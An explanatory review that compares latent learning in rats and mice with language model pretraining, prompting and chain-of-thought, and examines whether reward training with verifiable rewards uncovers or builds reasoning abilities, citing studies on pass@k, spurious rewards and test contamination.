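The mice that already knew the textures learned much faster. One of them began its first day of task training by licking in both corridors, but after about ten trials it stopped licking in the one without water. Mice from the other two groups could not yet tell the corridors apart on the first day they had to lick. By the fifth day, all three groups discriminated well, so a researcher who tested the mice only at the end would have found no effect of the early experience.

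The 1940s arguments about hidden rewards apply here too. On the last two days of pretraining, the mice learned to drink from the spout after the corridors disappeared from the screens, so water did follow the virtual runs. But the mice that saw gratings had the same spout training and did not benefit from it. The water also followed visits to both textured corridors, so it could not have taught a mouse to prefer one. The seven mice that saw gratings are a good naive control group, but a small one. The experimenters also could not be blinded to which mice were short of water.

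The evidence linking the brain changes to the behavioural advantage is weaker. The researchers tested behaviour in one group of mice and recorded brain activity in another, and nobody blocked the changes in the middle visual areas to see whether the advantage disappeared. Drieu and colleagues did interfere with the cortex, but in mice that were learning for water. Unrewarded exposure also had little room to help those mice, because their auditory cortex could distinguish the tones from the start. Such exposure probably helps most when the things an animal must later tell apart are hard to distinguish.

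### Learning without a hippocampus

In their 1978 book, O'Keefe and Nadel placed the brain's map of space in the hippocampus. If latent learning of a maze depends on that map, animals without a hippocampus should be bad at it. But an animal may be able to pass a latent learning test without a map. In *The Role of Local, Distal, and Global Information in Latent Spatial Learning*, Gilroy and Pearce (2014) repeatedly put rats on a platform just under the water in one corner of a square pool, for 30 seconds at a time. The rats had never swum in that pool. When the experimenters removed the platform and released the rats in the middle, the rats spent most of their time searching in that corner.

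The rats had not made any turns, so reward for turning could not have produced this. But they could recognise the corner by the brightness of the walls beside it, and in a later experiment by the walls opposite. Gilroy and Pearce found no evidence that the rats had learned how the platform related to the shape of the pool as a whole. A rat that connects a place with the sights around it can find its way back without a cognitive map.

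Results from animals with a damaged hippocampus fit this distinction fairly well. *The Role of the Hippocampus in Passive and Active Spatial Learning* describes experiments by White and colleagues in which rats first explored an eight-armed maze without food. The experimenters then confined them to the ends of two arms in turn, with food in only one, and afterwards let them choose between the two. When the arms were next to each other, normal rats preferred the one where they had eaten, but rats without a working hippocampus did not. When the arms were on opposite sides of the maze, damage to the fibres that connect the hippocampus with other regions made no difference. Opposite arms face different parts of the room, so a rat can link each arm with different landmarks. From neighbouring arms it sees the same landmarks and has to learn how they are arranged.

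The results of other lesion experiments also depended on the task. In *Hippocampal Lesions Impair Rapid Learning of a Continuous Spatial Alternation Task*, rats with hippocampal damage ran a straight track for food without difficulty, but they made more errors and learned more slowly when they had to alternate between the arms of a W-shaped track. But in *Association rules for rat spatial learning*, rats with similar damage were as good as normal rats at learning which of two places contained food, as long as they always approached each place from the same direction.

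The strongest challenge to the hippocampus's role comes from mutant mice born without a hippocampus or most of the neocortex. In *Mice in the Manhattan Maze*, Zheng, Guimarães and colleagues (2024) tested these mice and 28 normal ones in a maze with two layers of corridors at right angles to each other. A sheet with holes separates the layers, and changing the sheet creates a new maze. A mouse had to make nine correct turns to get from one water port to the other. The normal mice learned their first route in about ten round trips and new routes the next day in about three. Their first trip back took half as long as their first trip out, although they had never run the route in that direction. They may have been faster because they had learned the layout on the way out, or because they had had time to get used to the maze.

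The mutants took two to three times as long at first, but they learned several mazes and got faster at learning new ones. One still knew its first maze after two months. Zheng, Turan and colleagues (2025), in *Cognition Without Cortex*, traced the delay to finding the water. Mutants took about three times as long as normal mice to find it, but then learned a short route to it after a single experience, as normal mice did.

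*Rapid spatial cognition in mice, with and without neocortex and hippocampus* (Zheng, Guimarães and colleagues, 2026), the fullest account so far, concludes that mice do not strictly need either the neocortex or the hippocampus for rapid spatial learning. Its computer modelling suggests that much of the learning takes place before the first reward, while the mouse builds a model of its surroundings, which would be latent learning in Tolman's sense. This evidence is less direct than a comparison with mice that had not explored, because it depends on the computer model describing the animals well.

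The mutants had lacked these structures since birth, and other parts of their brains may have taken over the work. Zheng and colleagues argue that a few hours in a maze give the rest of the brain little time to reorganise for the task. That is reasonable, but it doesn't rule out reorganisation during the months of development before the experiment. Adult mice that had only recently lost the tissue would be a better test.

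A mouse may also be able to do without a brain structure that it normally uses. Lesion studies had suggested that animals can learn simple sound tasks without the auditory cortex, but otherwise normal mice learned more slowly when Drieu and colleagues switched it off only for short periods. The same could be true of the hippocampus. The mutants' one clear weakness was that they explored inefficiently, and an animal would learn the layout while exploring, before it has any reward. Researchers could test whether normal mice use the hippocampus for latent learning by silencing it while the mice explore and letting it recover before they find water.

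## Language model pretraining as learning without a task reward

A mouse that explores a maze before finding water learns a layout it has no use for yet. Similarly, a language model is trained on text before anyone gives it a task. Pretraining teaches the model to give a higher probability to the token that comes next by lowering its average *loss*, which is $-\log p$ for a token that the model gave probability $p$. This objective contains nothing about arithmetic, translation or people, but a model that can deal with all three predicts text better.

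Suppose a web page contains the words "48 plus 76 is 124", and the total is a single token. A model that can recognize a sum of two numbers below 100 but can't compute it might spread its probability evenly over the 199 possible totals, for a loss of about 5.3 on that token. A model that can add might give the right total a probability of 0.9, for a loss of about 0.1. Similarly, when a French sentence follows its English original, a model that has learned some French can narrow down each next word.

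Prediction can also require a guess about the writer. In *Language Models as Agent Models*, Andreas (2022) imagines a text that starts to present the best evidence that rutabagas are sentient. To predict the rest, a model needs some idea of what else a person with that belief would say. Andreas tested this with an artificial encyclopedia written by three types of author. One believed one set of statements, another believed a different set, and the third believed both. Andreas trained a small network on 10,000 articles without author labels. The network's internal activity halfway through an article was enough to identify the type of author 98% of the time.

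Andreas also describes a 2017 experiment by Radford and colleagues, who trained a network to predict the text of 82 million Amazon reviews without showing it the star ratings. One unit in the network tracked whether a review was positive or negative with 92% accuracy. When the researchers held that unit at an extreme value, the network wrote strongly positive or negative reviews to match. The network learned to represent sentiment and use it in writing only because this helped it predict the next character or word.

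### Where the maze comparison holds and where it breaks

Lampinen, Engelcke and colleagues (2025), in *Latent learning*, describe the rat and the language model with the same three parts: a sequence of inputs, a cue that specifies a task, and an output that depends on both. For a rat, the inputs are what it has seen and done in the maze, the cue is a place to reach, and the output is the next move. For a model, they can be a document, a question about it and the answer. The comparison with Tolman and Honzik's experiment then looks like this:

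| | Late-fed rats of 1930 | Language model |
|---|---|---|
| Exposure | Ten daily runs through a maze with an empty end box | Predicting up to trillions of tokens of text |
| Goal | Food, for a hungry animal | A correct answer, which matters to the user |
| Cue | One meal in the end box | A prompt containing a question, instructions or examples |
| Test | Errors on the next run | Score on the answers, with the parameters fixed |
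| Naive control | Rats new to the maze | The same network before pretraining |

The naive control is easier to interpret for a model than for a rat. A network with random parameters produces gibberish in response to any prompt, so whatever the pretrained network can do when prompted depends on its pretraining.

The comparison is weakest on feedback. Psychologists argued for two decades over whether a rat in an empty maze got any reward at all, but a language model gets feedback on every token, and some of it amounts to a task reward. If the training text contains "48 plus 76 is 124", the loss on the last token depends on how well the model does a sum that a tester might later set. Pretraining is free of task reward only to the extent that the text doesn't contain the task along with its answer.

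In *Language Models are Few-Shot Learners*, Brown, Mann and colleagues (2020) searched GPT-3's training text for 2,000 of the three-digit additions they had tested it on and found 17. They found 2 of 2,000 subtractions. GPT-3 had presumably practised arithmetic on many other problems in that text, though. Brown and colleagues also note that the loss weights every token equally, regardless of which ones matter to people. If one token in a million is the answer to an addition, learning to add lowers the average loss by only about 0.000005.

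A second difference is that text records people pursuing goals. Blodgett's rats explored a maze without food, while a language model is trained on solved homework, finished translations and legal arguments, written by people who had reasons to do them well. It is as if the rats had watched thousands of trained rats run straight to the food. Some of pretraining is better described as learning from demonstrations than as exploration.

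Finally, a prompt specifies a task without supplying a motive. Hungry rats wanted the food, whereas a base model continues a text in whatever way its training makes likely. When Brown and colleagues gave GPT-3 a possible first sentence of a news article, it often treated the sentence as a tweet and wrote replies or follow-up tweets. When they instead gave it three news articles followed by the title and subtitle of another, it reliably wrote a short article. The examples changed what kind of text the model was continuing without giving it a motive to write news, which is more like showing a rat which maze it is in than making it hungry.

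This means a base model can answer wrongly for a reason that doesn't apply to rats. Andreas gave a version of GPT-3 a story in which Pat watches someone drop a bowling ball and a leaf in a vacuum chamber. If the story called Pat a physicist, the model had Pat predict that they would fall at the same rate. If the story said Pat had never seen the demonstration, the model had Pat predict that the ball would land first, then explained why Pat was wrong. The model could produce the correct physics in both cases, but the prediction it gave Pat depended on how the story described Pat. Later training by reward brings a model closer to having something like an incentive, which makes this less of a problem.

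### Examples in the prompt

Brown and colleagues tested GPT-3, a model with 175 billion parameters, without any fine-tuning. They gave it an instruction alone (*zero-shot* prompting), an instruction with one solved example (*one-shot*), or as many examples as would fit in its context window, typically 10 to 100 (*few-shot*).

| Task | Instruction only | One example | Many examples |
|---|---|---|---|
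| Adding four-digit numbers | 4.0% | 14.0% | 25.5% |
| Multiplying two-digit numbers | 19.8% | 27.4% | 29.2% |
| Removing symbols inserted into a word | 8.3% | 45.4% | 67.2% |
| Restoring a word whose letters have been rotated | 3.7% | 21.7% | 37.9% |
| Restoring a word spelled backwards | 0.1% | 0.5% | 0.4% |

The failure on backwards words shows that examples can't make a model do just anything. Model size also mattered. With many examples, GPT-3 got every two-digit addition right, but a version with 13 billion parameters got only about half right.

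Some of the abilities in the table may not have been latent, because examples in a prompt can teach a task as well as reveal an ability. Brown and colleagues can't tell how far GPT-3 was recognising tasks it had learned in pretraining and how far it was learning them from the examples in the prompt. Its ability to translate must come from pretraining, since a few dozen sentences aren't enough to teach French. The word puzzles hardly ever occur in ordinary text, and GPT-3 could rarely solve them from an instruction alone, so Brown and colleagues think it probably learned those from the examples. If so, the latent ability was a general one for picking up patterns from a prompt.

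### Room to write out the steps

GPT-3 and its contemporaries did badly on problems that take several steps. Wei, Wang and colleagues (2022), in *Chain-of-Thought Prompting Elicits Reasoning in Large Language Models*, improved the results by changing the examples in the prompt. A standard example gave a question about tennis balls and the answer, 11. They added the steps before the answer, showing that two cans of three balls make 6, and that 5 and 6 make 11. With eight such examples, Google's PaLM, a model with 540 billion parameters, solved 57% of the school mathematics problems in the GSM8K test, up from 18% with standard examples. Only models with around 100 billion parameters or more benefited. Smaller models wrote fluent but illogical steps and often did worse than with standard examples.

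The models seem to have used the written steps to work out the answer, as a person uses pen and paper. Standard prompts had left them no room to do this. Wei and colleagues found that examples with the working placed after the answer barely helped, though they should have helped if the examples just reminded the model of relevant knowledge. Having the model write a row of dots before answering, which gave it more computation but no steps, did not help either.

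In *Large Language Models are Zero-Shot Reasoners*, Kojima, Gu and colleagues (2022) dropped the examples from the prompt and added one sentence, "Let's think step by step." Adding the sentence raised accuracy on GSM8K from 10.4% to 40.7% for a version of GPT-3 trained to follow instructions, and from 12.5% to 43.0% for PaLM. This is better evidence of an existing ability than the few-shot results, because the sentence contains no mathematics for the model to learn from.

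Some of the gains in the same paper came from getting the model to answer in the right form. On questions about whether a coin is still heads up after several people may have flipped it, the sentence raised the score from 13% to 91%. But a different phrase for requesting the final answer, with no reasoning, raised it to 54%, which is about what guessing would get on a yes-or-no question. The original score was low mostly because the model often answered in the wrong form.

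Much of this prompting is unnecessary for newer models. Pushkin, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *Soft Guidance Starts to Outperform CoT Prompting as LLMs Improve*, found that Mathstral, a small mathematics model, solved 83.8% of the GSM8K problems when given only the problem, and at most 74.2% when also given worked examples from the dataset. They tested just three models, all now old, but *Revisiting Chain-of-Thought Prompting* (2025) also found that for strong models, worked examples mainly show what format to answer in. Meincke, Mollick and colleagues (2025), in *The Decreasing Value of Chain of Thought in Prompting*, report that asking models to think step by step barely helps those already trained to reason before answering, and makes them take 20% to 80% longer.

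The written reasoning steps still matter. Ariel, Hadad and colleagues (2026), in *Spontaneous reasoning reorders language models' gains from chain-of-thought*, found that 29 open models, told not to show any working, still answered at length about a third of the time. The researchers forced a direct answer by writing its opening words and cutting the model off after 16 tokens. On competition mathematics, the commercial model Qwen4-Max, with its reasoning mode off, scored only 2.7 points higher with a step-by-step prompt than when simply asked for the answer, but 16.0 points higher than when forced to answer directly.

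Ariel and colleagues also found that few-shot prompts can now hide an ability. When the prompt included five example problems with answers but no reasoning, the 29 models nearly stopped writing out their own reasoning, and their average accuracy on GSM8K fell by almost 6 points. Three leading developers no longer let users switch off reasoning in their flagship models, so testing what these models can do without it requires either forcing an answer or asking the model not to reason, which it may do anyway.

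### Small blue circles

Researchers can elicit an ability by prompting a model or by changing its internal activity directly. Park, Okawa and colleagues (2024) used this second method in *Emergence of Hidden Capabilities* to find out when a model acquires an ability and when it starts to show it. They trained small image generators on pictures of large red circles, large blue circles and small red circles. Each picture came with numbers for its colour and size, which served as the prompt. The training set had no small blue circles, so no feedback depended on drawing one.

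At intervals during training, Park and colleagues tried three ways of getting the model to produce a small blue circle: an ordinary prompt, an exaggerated prompt that asked for a stronger blue than any in training, and an ordinary prompt combined with an internal change that strengthened the component for blue. In all five training runs, the exaggerated prompt and the internal change began to work after about 6,000 steps. The ordinary prompt began to work at about 8,000 steps in some runs and never did in others.

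The internal change was not enough to produce the drawings by itself. The same change failed before about 6,000 steps, when the models still tended to produce one of the combinations they had seen. Park and colleagues also took the part of the network that processes prompts from the end of a successful run and put it into earlier versions of the same model. Ordinary prompts then worked from about the same point in training as the other two methods. The rest of the network could already draw small blue circles by then, and the remaining training mostly connected the prompt to that ability.

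Kuchibhotla's mice also gave different results on two tests at the same stage of training. Blodgett's rats, however, showed what they had learned after a single meal, while a request was not enough to bring out what the image generators had learned. In the runs where ordinary prompts never worked, a tester who used only those prompts would have concluded that the model lacked the ability.

Training a model on photographs of celebrities produced a similar result. The model had seen no women in hats, and in 2 million training steps it never learned to produce them from an ordinary prompt. After about 500,000 steps, however, an internal change could make it produce them. *Swing-by Dynamics in Concept Learning and Compositional Generalization* (2024) later reproduced the main features of the learning process in simple mathematical models, so these features are probably not specific to one program.

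The experiment used a much simpler setting than a large language model. Park and colleagues studied two properties with two values each, and they knew which combination was missing and what to strengthen. Nobody knows what to strengthen in a language model to bring out an unsuspected ability in chemistry, for example. An exaggerated prompt also specifies more blue than an ordinary one, so it might have worked because the model's response to colour was still weak, not because the ability was already fully formed. Park and colleagues only hypothesize that generative models in general have hidden capabilities that they acquire suddenly.

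### Early signs in language models

Several papers from 2026 look for the same order of events in language models. They often use a classifier, a small program trained to read information from a model's internal activity. *Learning to Read Out* (2026) applies one to Pythia, a family of models whose developers published versions from throughout pretraining. Early in pretraining, the classifier could tell whether the subject of a sentence was singular or plural before the model's choice of verb reflected it. In a smaller Pythia model, the output stage lagged behind the rest of the network, as it had in the image generators. Replacing the final layer, which turns internal activity into token probabilities, with the one from step 1,000 lowered the loss of the step-256 version by 1.50 and that of the step-512 version by 0.15.

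*A Closer Look at Language Model Introspection* (2026) reports a wider gap between what a classifier can detect inside a model and what the model can report. The researchers inserted an artificial signal into a model's internal activity and asked the model to locate it. After 8.4 billion tokens of pretraining, a classifier located the signal 98.3% of the time, while the model's answers were at chance, 11.1%. By the end of pretraining, the model answered correctly 89.6% of the time, with no post-training. But the classifier also scored 37.2% on the untrained network, far above chance, so part of its success did not depend on what the model had learned. *Decodable In-Context State and Model Output Across Training* (2026) adds that reading information from a model doesn't establish that the model uses it.

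A model can also learn a component of an ability before it has the ability itself. According to *Capability Emergence Can Be Forecast* (2026), models learn to look back at the previous token, a skill needed to copy repeated sequences, before they can do the copying. This is ordinary development, and no prompt could have made the models copy sequences sooner.

The timing seems less regular in language models than in Park's image generators, where the ability appeared at about the same step in every run. *Emergent Capabilities Arise Randomly from Learning Sparse Attention Patterns* (2026) compared ten runs at each of five Pythia model sizes and found that sudden gains came at different times depending on the random starting parameters. The order in which skills emerge may be more stable than the timing. *What do Language Models Learn and When?* (2026) finds that this order is much the same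 across several families of models.

Researchers also disagree about how much a trained model knows without showing it. In *Inside-Out*, Gekhman, Ben David and colleagues (2025) asked three models about 1,700 factual questions, such as who someone's spouse was, and sampled 1,000 answers to each. They measured knowledge as the share of correct-incorrect answer pairs in which the correct answer scored higher. A classifier that read the models' internal activity revealed on average 40% more knowledge than the best scores based on the models' output probabilities. For 9% of the questions, the classifier ranked the right answer first although the model never produced it in 1,000 attempts.

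*Do Hidden States Know More Than the Model Says?* (2026) concludes "Mostly Not". *When Do Internal Probes Beat Reading the Answer?* (2026) gives one reason why the difference between hidden states and answers can be smaller than it looks. On a test of whether a conclusion follows from its premises, the gap between a model's scores for "yes" and "no" separated valid from invalid conclusions well, even when the model's answer did not. A model that leans towards "yes" may say it every time, but by a larger margin when the conclusion is valid. This doesn't explain the result from Gekhman and colleagues, because they had already compared their classifier with the models' output probabilities. However, they trained the classifier on about 2,000 questions with marked answers, while the output probabilities had no such training, and the classifier's advantage ranged from 14% in one model to 57% in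 another.

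## Whether reward training uncovers abilities or builds them

When developers reward a language model for correct answers to checkable problems, its scores usually rise, often by a lot. This improvement is as hard to interpret as that of a rat rewarded with food, because the reward could be teaching the model something new or getting it to use what it had already learned.

Researchers call this method *reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards*. In a common version, GRPO (Group Relative Policy Optimization), the model writes a group of responses to each problem, and a program gives each response a reward $r_i$, usually 1 if the answer is correct and 0 if it isn't. The *advantage* of a response compares its reward with those of the rest of the group:

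$$\hat{A}_i = \frac{r_i - \mathrm{mean}(r)}{\mathrm{std}(r)}$$

If two of eight responses are correct, each of those gets an advantage of 1.73 and each of the others −0.58. Training then makes the tokens in the correct responses more likely and those in the others less likely. If all eight are wrong, every advantage is zero and the model learns nothing from that problem.

Reward training can only strengthen solutions that the model already finds sometimes, so there is reason to expect it mostly to uncover abilities. But a model that gets better at easy problems may start to solve harder ones occasionally, and training can then strengthen those solutions. Enough rounds of this could build an ability that the model did not have before.

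### Many attempts at one problem

To see what a model could do before reward training, researchers let it try each problem many times. The measure they use, *pass@k*, is the probability that at least one of $k$ sampled answers is correct. If each sample is correct with probability $p$, then

$$\text{pass@}k = 1-(1-p)^k$$

A model that solves a problem in 1% of its samples has a 92% chance of solving it at least once in 256 samples (pass@256). If reward training raises the 1% to 60%, accuracy on a single try rises sixtyfold, but pass@256 rises only from 92% to almost 100%. The model could already solve the problem and now does so far more reliably.

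Researchers average pass@k over all the problems in a test, and a model that scores lower than another at small $k$ can score higher at large $k$. For example, one model might have a 1% chance of solving each problem on any attempt, while another always solves 60% of the problems and never solves the rest. The first model's score rises from 1% with one attempt per problem to 92% with 256, while the second's stays at 60%.

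In *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*, Yue, Chen and colleagues (2025) found a milder version of this crossing. They compared models before and after reward training on mathematics, programming and questions about images. The reward-trained models did better with one attempt per problem, but the original models overtook them when both had tens or hundreds of attempts. On the Minerva mathematics test, a base model with 32 billion parameters solved about 9% more of the problems than its reward-trained version when both had 128 attempts. In another run, accuracy on the training problems rose from 26.1% to 42.5% during reward training, while pass@256, the share of problems solved at least once in 256 attempts, fell.

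Some of the base models' successes could be lucky guesses. Answers in the AIME, an American mathematics competition, are whole numbers from 0 to 999, so 256 random guesses would include the right one about 23% of the time. To check, Yue and colleagues read the working behind correct answers to the hardest problems the models had solved. In GSM8K, the base model produced at least one sound solution to 24 of 25 such problems, and the reward-trained model to 23 of 25. In the AIME, the base model did so for five of the six problems they could judge. The same crossing appeared in programming tests, which are almost impossible to pass by guessing. Luck therefore doesn't explain the result, though it may exaggerate it in the AIME, where a base model's answers tend to be more varied.

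In *What RL Brings to Reasoning*, Zhang, Lu and colleagues (2026) found a similar pattern with a newer model, Qwen3-4B, on 120 AIME problems, but the base model only caught up with the reward-trained one.

| | 1 attempt | 16 attempts | 64 attempts | 256 attempts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Base model | 10.3% | 31.0% | 43.3% | 61.6% |
| Reward-trained model | 19.8% | 39.4% | 51.9% | 61.4% |
| Base model with some tokens from the trained model | 19.0% | 41.7% | 54.7% | 67.5% |

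For the last row, Zhang and colleagues ran both models together. The base model generated the response, but wherever the two models' top-ranked next tokens differed, the researchers used the trained model's token. These substitutions affected about 4% of tokens, yet they recovered 90.5% of the gain from reward training in the main experiment. Just making the base model begin with "Alright", the trained model's usual opening, recovered 35%.

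The base model could evidently write most of a good solution but needed help at a few points. Imitating the trained model's habits was not enough. The trained model often wrote "Wait" before checking its work, but when Zhang and colleagues inserted "Wait" into the base model's responses by a fixed rule, accuracy fell from 10.0% to 4.5%. Reward training seems to have improved the model's choice of what to write at particular points. Whether that counts as a new ability is debatable, and Zhang and colleagues don't claim to settle it.

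### Drawing better answers without training

If reward training only makes good answers more frequent, a better way of sampling from the base model might do the same job. Karan and Du (2025), in *Reasoning with Sampling*, raised the probability of each complete response to a power and sampled from the result:

$$\pi_\alpha(y \mid x) \propto p(y \mid x)^\alpha$$

With $\alpha$ above 1, this favours responses that the model was already likely to give. *Reasoning with Sampling* (2026), a later paper with the same main title, explains how this differs from lowering the sampling temperature, which favours likely tokens one at a time. Suppose a model starts with "First" 60% of the time and then continues in one of six equally likely ways, so each full response has probability 0.1. The other 40% of the time, it starts with "Let" and always continues the same way. With $\alpha = 4$, sharpening only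 the first token gives "First" a probability of about 84%. Sharpening whole responses gives "Let" about 98%, because the response that starts with "Let" is the most likely one.

Karan and Du report that with one attempt per problem, their method matches and sometimes beats reward training, without changing any parameters. It is slow, but *Power-SMC* (2026) reaches similar accuracy 7 to 40 times faster.

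The method has done much worse on harder problems. Zhang and colleagues found that it recovered only 18% to 27% of the gain from reward training on MATH-500, a set of 500 competition-style problems, and brought no consistent gain on the AIME. Its responses there also ended without an answer more often, 22.4% of the time instead of 12.2%, so a higher length limit might have helped. So far, sharpening explains part of reward training's effect on moderately hard problems and little of its effect on very hard ones.

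### Rewards by coin toss

Shao, Li and colleagues (2025) give a more surprising argument for uncovering in *Spurious Rewards*. They trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B, a mathematics model that initially scored 49.4% on MATH-500, by giving each response a reward of 1 or 0 at random. Random rewards raised its score by 21.4 percentage points, compared with 24.1 for rewarding particular wrong answers and 29.1 for rewarding correct ones. Random rewards contain no information about mathematics, so whatever improved must have been in the model already.

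Shao and colleagues traced much of the gain to the model's tendency to write Python code in its working, though it could not run the code. Before training, the model wrote code in 65% of its responses, and those responses were more accurate than the rest. Training with random rewards raised the share to over 90%. Making the model begin its responses with "Let's solve this using Python" raised its score by 15 points without any training.

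Random rewards push each token up as often as down, but Shao and colleagues suspect that a feature of GRPO called *clipping* keeps these changes from cancelling out. Once a token's probability has risen by more than a set amount in one round of training, typically 20%, clipping blocks further increases but not decreases, so on average later updates push it back down. The reverse happens to a token that has fallen too far. But a token with a probability of 0.85 can't rise by 20%, because its probability would have to reach 1.02, so clipping can only correct it upwards. Clipping therefore makes a model more likely to write what it already tends to write.

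Training with random rewards improved Qwen models, but Llama and OLMo models gained little or got worse. One explanation is that Llama and OLMo lacked a good habit for the training to amplify. Another is that the Qwen models had already seen the test.

Wu, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Reasoning or Memorization?*, gave Qwen2.5-Math-7B the first 60% of each MATH-500 problem. It completed 54.6% of the problems word for word and answered 53.6% correctly without seeing the rest. Llama3.1-8B completed 3.8%. On a test published after the Qwen model's release, Qwen completed none of the problems and answered 2% correctly. Wu and colleagues concluded that Qwen's pretraining text had included the MATH-500 problems and their solutions, and that random rewards had helped it retrieve remembered answers. *Spurious Rewards Paradox* (2026) develops the same hypothesis.

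They then wrote a program to generate new arithmetic problems of 5 or 10 steps. Rewards for accurate answers steadily improved the Qwen model on these problems, while random rewards gave small, unstable gains that faded on the longer ones. Shao and colleagues' own results are consistent with this. On the 2025 AIME, which was written after the models' training data ended, their flawed rewards changed scores by −0.4 to 4.5 points. In the revised summary of their paper, they warn that large gains from random rewards may not reflect real improvements in capability.

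Even if the contamination objection is right, the gain from random rewards still comes from pretraining. In that case, the model may be recalling answers it has already seen. Remembered answers are a kind of latent knowledge, but they are little evidence of whether the model can solve new problems.

Contamination can't be the whole explanation, though. In *Probe with Participation Trophies*, Mao, Yu and colleagues (2026) obtained gains from random rewards on newly generated problems, using versions of OLMo-2 saved during its development. They took one version from the end of pretraining and another from slightly later, after it had started training on a more select set of texts. They trained both on the same saved responses with the same random rewards, 16 times each. With responses written by the earlier version, the later version gained 4.5 points on average, but its best run went from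 13.5% to 80.0%. The earlier version never got above 9.5%.

A run that reaches 80% while the average barely moves needs careful interpretation, because picking it out requires knowing the correct answers. However, picking one run out of 16 provides at most four bits of information, far too little to teach a model arithmetic, so the later version must already have had most of what it needed. Random rewards occasionally brought out this ability, but not reliably.

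The experiment also tests the argument in *Exploration vs Exploitation* (Chen and colleagues, 2026) that random rewards do less damage to accurate models because those models write fewer wrong answers that could be rewarded by chance. This can't explain why two models gained different amounts from the same responses. The review *Checking the Checkers* (2026) describes the cause of the random-reward gains as unresolved.

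### Pretraining that shows only after reward

Another result from Mao and colleagues is closer to Blodgett's experiment than any result with random rewards. Two versions of OLMo from different points in training both solved 3.5% of a set of arithmetic problems. After the same training with rewards for correct answers, one reached 8.5% in its best run and the other reached 55%.

An evaluator who looked only at the initial scores would have thought the two models equally capable. The difference in their training became visible only after reward was introduced, as it does with rats that have and haven't explored a maze. The comparison is good evidence that the results of reward training depend heavily on earlier training. It doesn't show that the better model could already do the arithmetic, because earlier learning can also make a new skill easier to acquire. Haney's rats, for example, still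 had to learn the route to the food, but exploring the maze first had left them less to learn.

### Signs that reward training builds something

Pass@k can detect new abilities gained in training. Yue and colleagues tested a model trained by *distillation*, meaning on solutions written by a stronger model. Its pass@k stayed well above the base model's at every number of attempts they tried. If reward training taught a model as much as distillation does, it should produce a similar lead over the base model.

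In 2025 researchers at NVIDIA proposed that earlier experiments had stopped too soon. Their method, prolonged reinforcement learning (ProRL), trains a model for thousands of steps on varied tasks. GRPO normally penalises a model for moving away from a fixed reference copy of itself. ProRL periodically replaces that copy with a more recent one, so the model can keep changing. NVIDIA's *Scaling LLM Reinforcement Learning with Prolonged Training Using ProRL v2* reports that a model with 1.5 billion parameters kept improving for more than 3,000 steps, both in pass@k and on single attempts. Its responses also shared fewer word sequences with the pretraining data. These results would be expected if training was building abilities, although a model can also phrase an old method in new words. Yue and colleagues had left open whether longer training would change their result.

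An overall pass@256 score can also hide new abilities. *Understanding Diversity Collapse in RLVR via the Lens of Overtraining* (2026) tracked problems that a base model had failed in all 256 attempts. During reward training, the model began to solve some of them but lost the ability to solve other problems it had solved before. The losses increasingly offset the gains, so the overall score could fall even as new abilities appeared. Training only on problems that the base model had not solved in eight attempts raised pass@256 above the base model's on difficult tests.

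The base model may already have been able to solve some of those newly solved problems. A model that solves a problem once in a thousand attempts has a 77% chance of failing 256 times in a row, and it still has a 23% chance of solving the problem in the next 256 attempts. A fair test would therefore compare the trained model with a second round of attempts by the base model. The training result is more persuasive, since chance on a retest would not favour the trained model. *Curriculum Reinforcement Learning Can Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (2026) also argues that reward training can go beyond the base model if it presents problems in a suitable order.

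Wu and colleagues' results on arithmetic problems are some evidence for the same side. After training with accurate rewards, the Qwen model's typical answer scored higher than the best of 16 answers from the original model. Wu and colleagues think the model learned to apply its single-step arithmetic reliably over many steps. Sixteen is a small number of attempts, but memory can't explain the improvement, because a program had just generated the problems.

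Evidence from the models' internal activity is mixed. *Mechanistically Interpreting the Role of Sample Difficulty in RLVR for LLMs* (2026) identified 13 features, or patterns of internal activity, that had no detectable connection with reasoning early in reward training but a clear one by the end. *RLVR Sharpens the Pencil, Not the Mind* (2026) concludes that reward training changes the model's choice of final output but leaves its internal representation of arithmetic errors largely unchanged. Both could be right, because a model might use an old representation of errors in a new procedure. A feature that becomes detectable during training may also have been present earlier but too weak to measure.

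### Blodgett's schedule with language models

Xiong, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Unrewarded Exploration in Large Language Models Reveals Latent Learning from Psychology*, copied the rat experiment more directly. They trained six Llama and Qwen models on mathematics problems under two schedules. In one, the models were rewarded for correct answers throughout, like Blodgett's always-fed rats. In the other, they first trained on their own unchecked responses and received rewards later.

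For the unrewarded stage, they kept the GRPO objective but set the advantage of every response to 1. It then simplifies to

$$J(\theta) = \mathbb{E}\left[\frac{1}{n}\sum_{t=1}^{n}\big(\min(\rho_t,\,1+\varepsilon) - \beta\, D_{\mathrm{KL}}\big)\right]$$

Here $\mathbb{E}$ is the average over problems and the model's responses, and $n$ is the length of a response in tokens. The ratio $\rho_t$ compares a token's current probability with its probability when the model wrote the response, and $\varepsilon$ is the clipping limit. The last term penalises the model for moving away from the reference copy. Training therefore makes the model's responses more likely, within limits, whether or not they are correct.

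The table gives average scores on six mathematics tests. The last column shows the same comparison between the two schedules but excludes the two smallest tests, AIME 2024 and AMC 2023.

| Model | Before | Unrewarded only | Rewarded throughout | Unrewarded, then rewarded | Advantage of staging | Same, four larger tests |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 1B | 7.8 | 12.1 | 22.2 | 23.8 | +1.6 | +1.8 |
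| Llama 3B | 17.8 | 25.8 | 39.1 | 39.5 | +0.4 | −2.5 |
| Llama 8B | 9.4 | 22.3 | 40.6 | 41.3 | +0.7 | +0.6 |
| Qwen 1.5B | 28.5 | 30.9 | 32.4 | 35.5 | +3.1 | +0.8 |
| Qwen 3B | 40.1 | 42.8 | 43.8 | 45.5 | +1.7 | +1.0 |
| Qwen 7B | 49.0 | 52.0 | 54.8 | 55.6 | +0.8 | +1.3 |

All six models improved without rewards and ended slightly higher on the staged schedule. Xiong and colleagues conclude that language models show the latent learning that Blodgett and Tolman found in rats.

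The advantage of staging is too small to support a strong conclusion. It averages 1.4 points, or 0.5 without the two smallest tests. One problem is worth 3.3 points on AIME 2024 and 2.5 on AMC 2023, so the largest advantage, for Qwen 1.5B, comes mostly from five more correct answers. Xiong and colleagues also report each model's best average score, which favours whichever schedule has more chances of a high score by luck. They list 500 steps for each kind of training, so the staged models may also have trained for longer.

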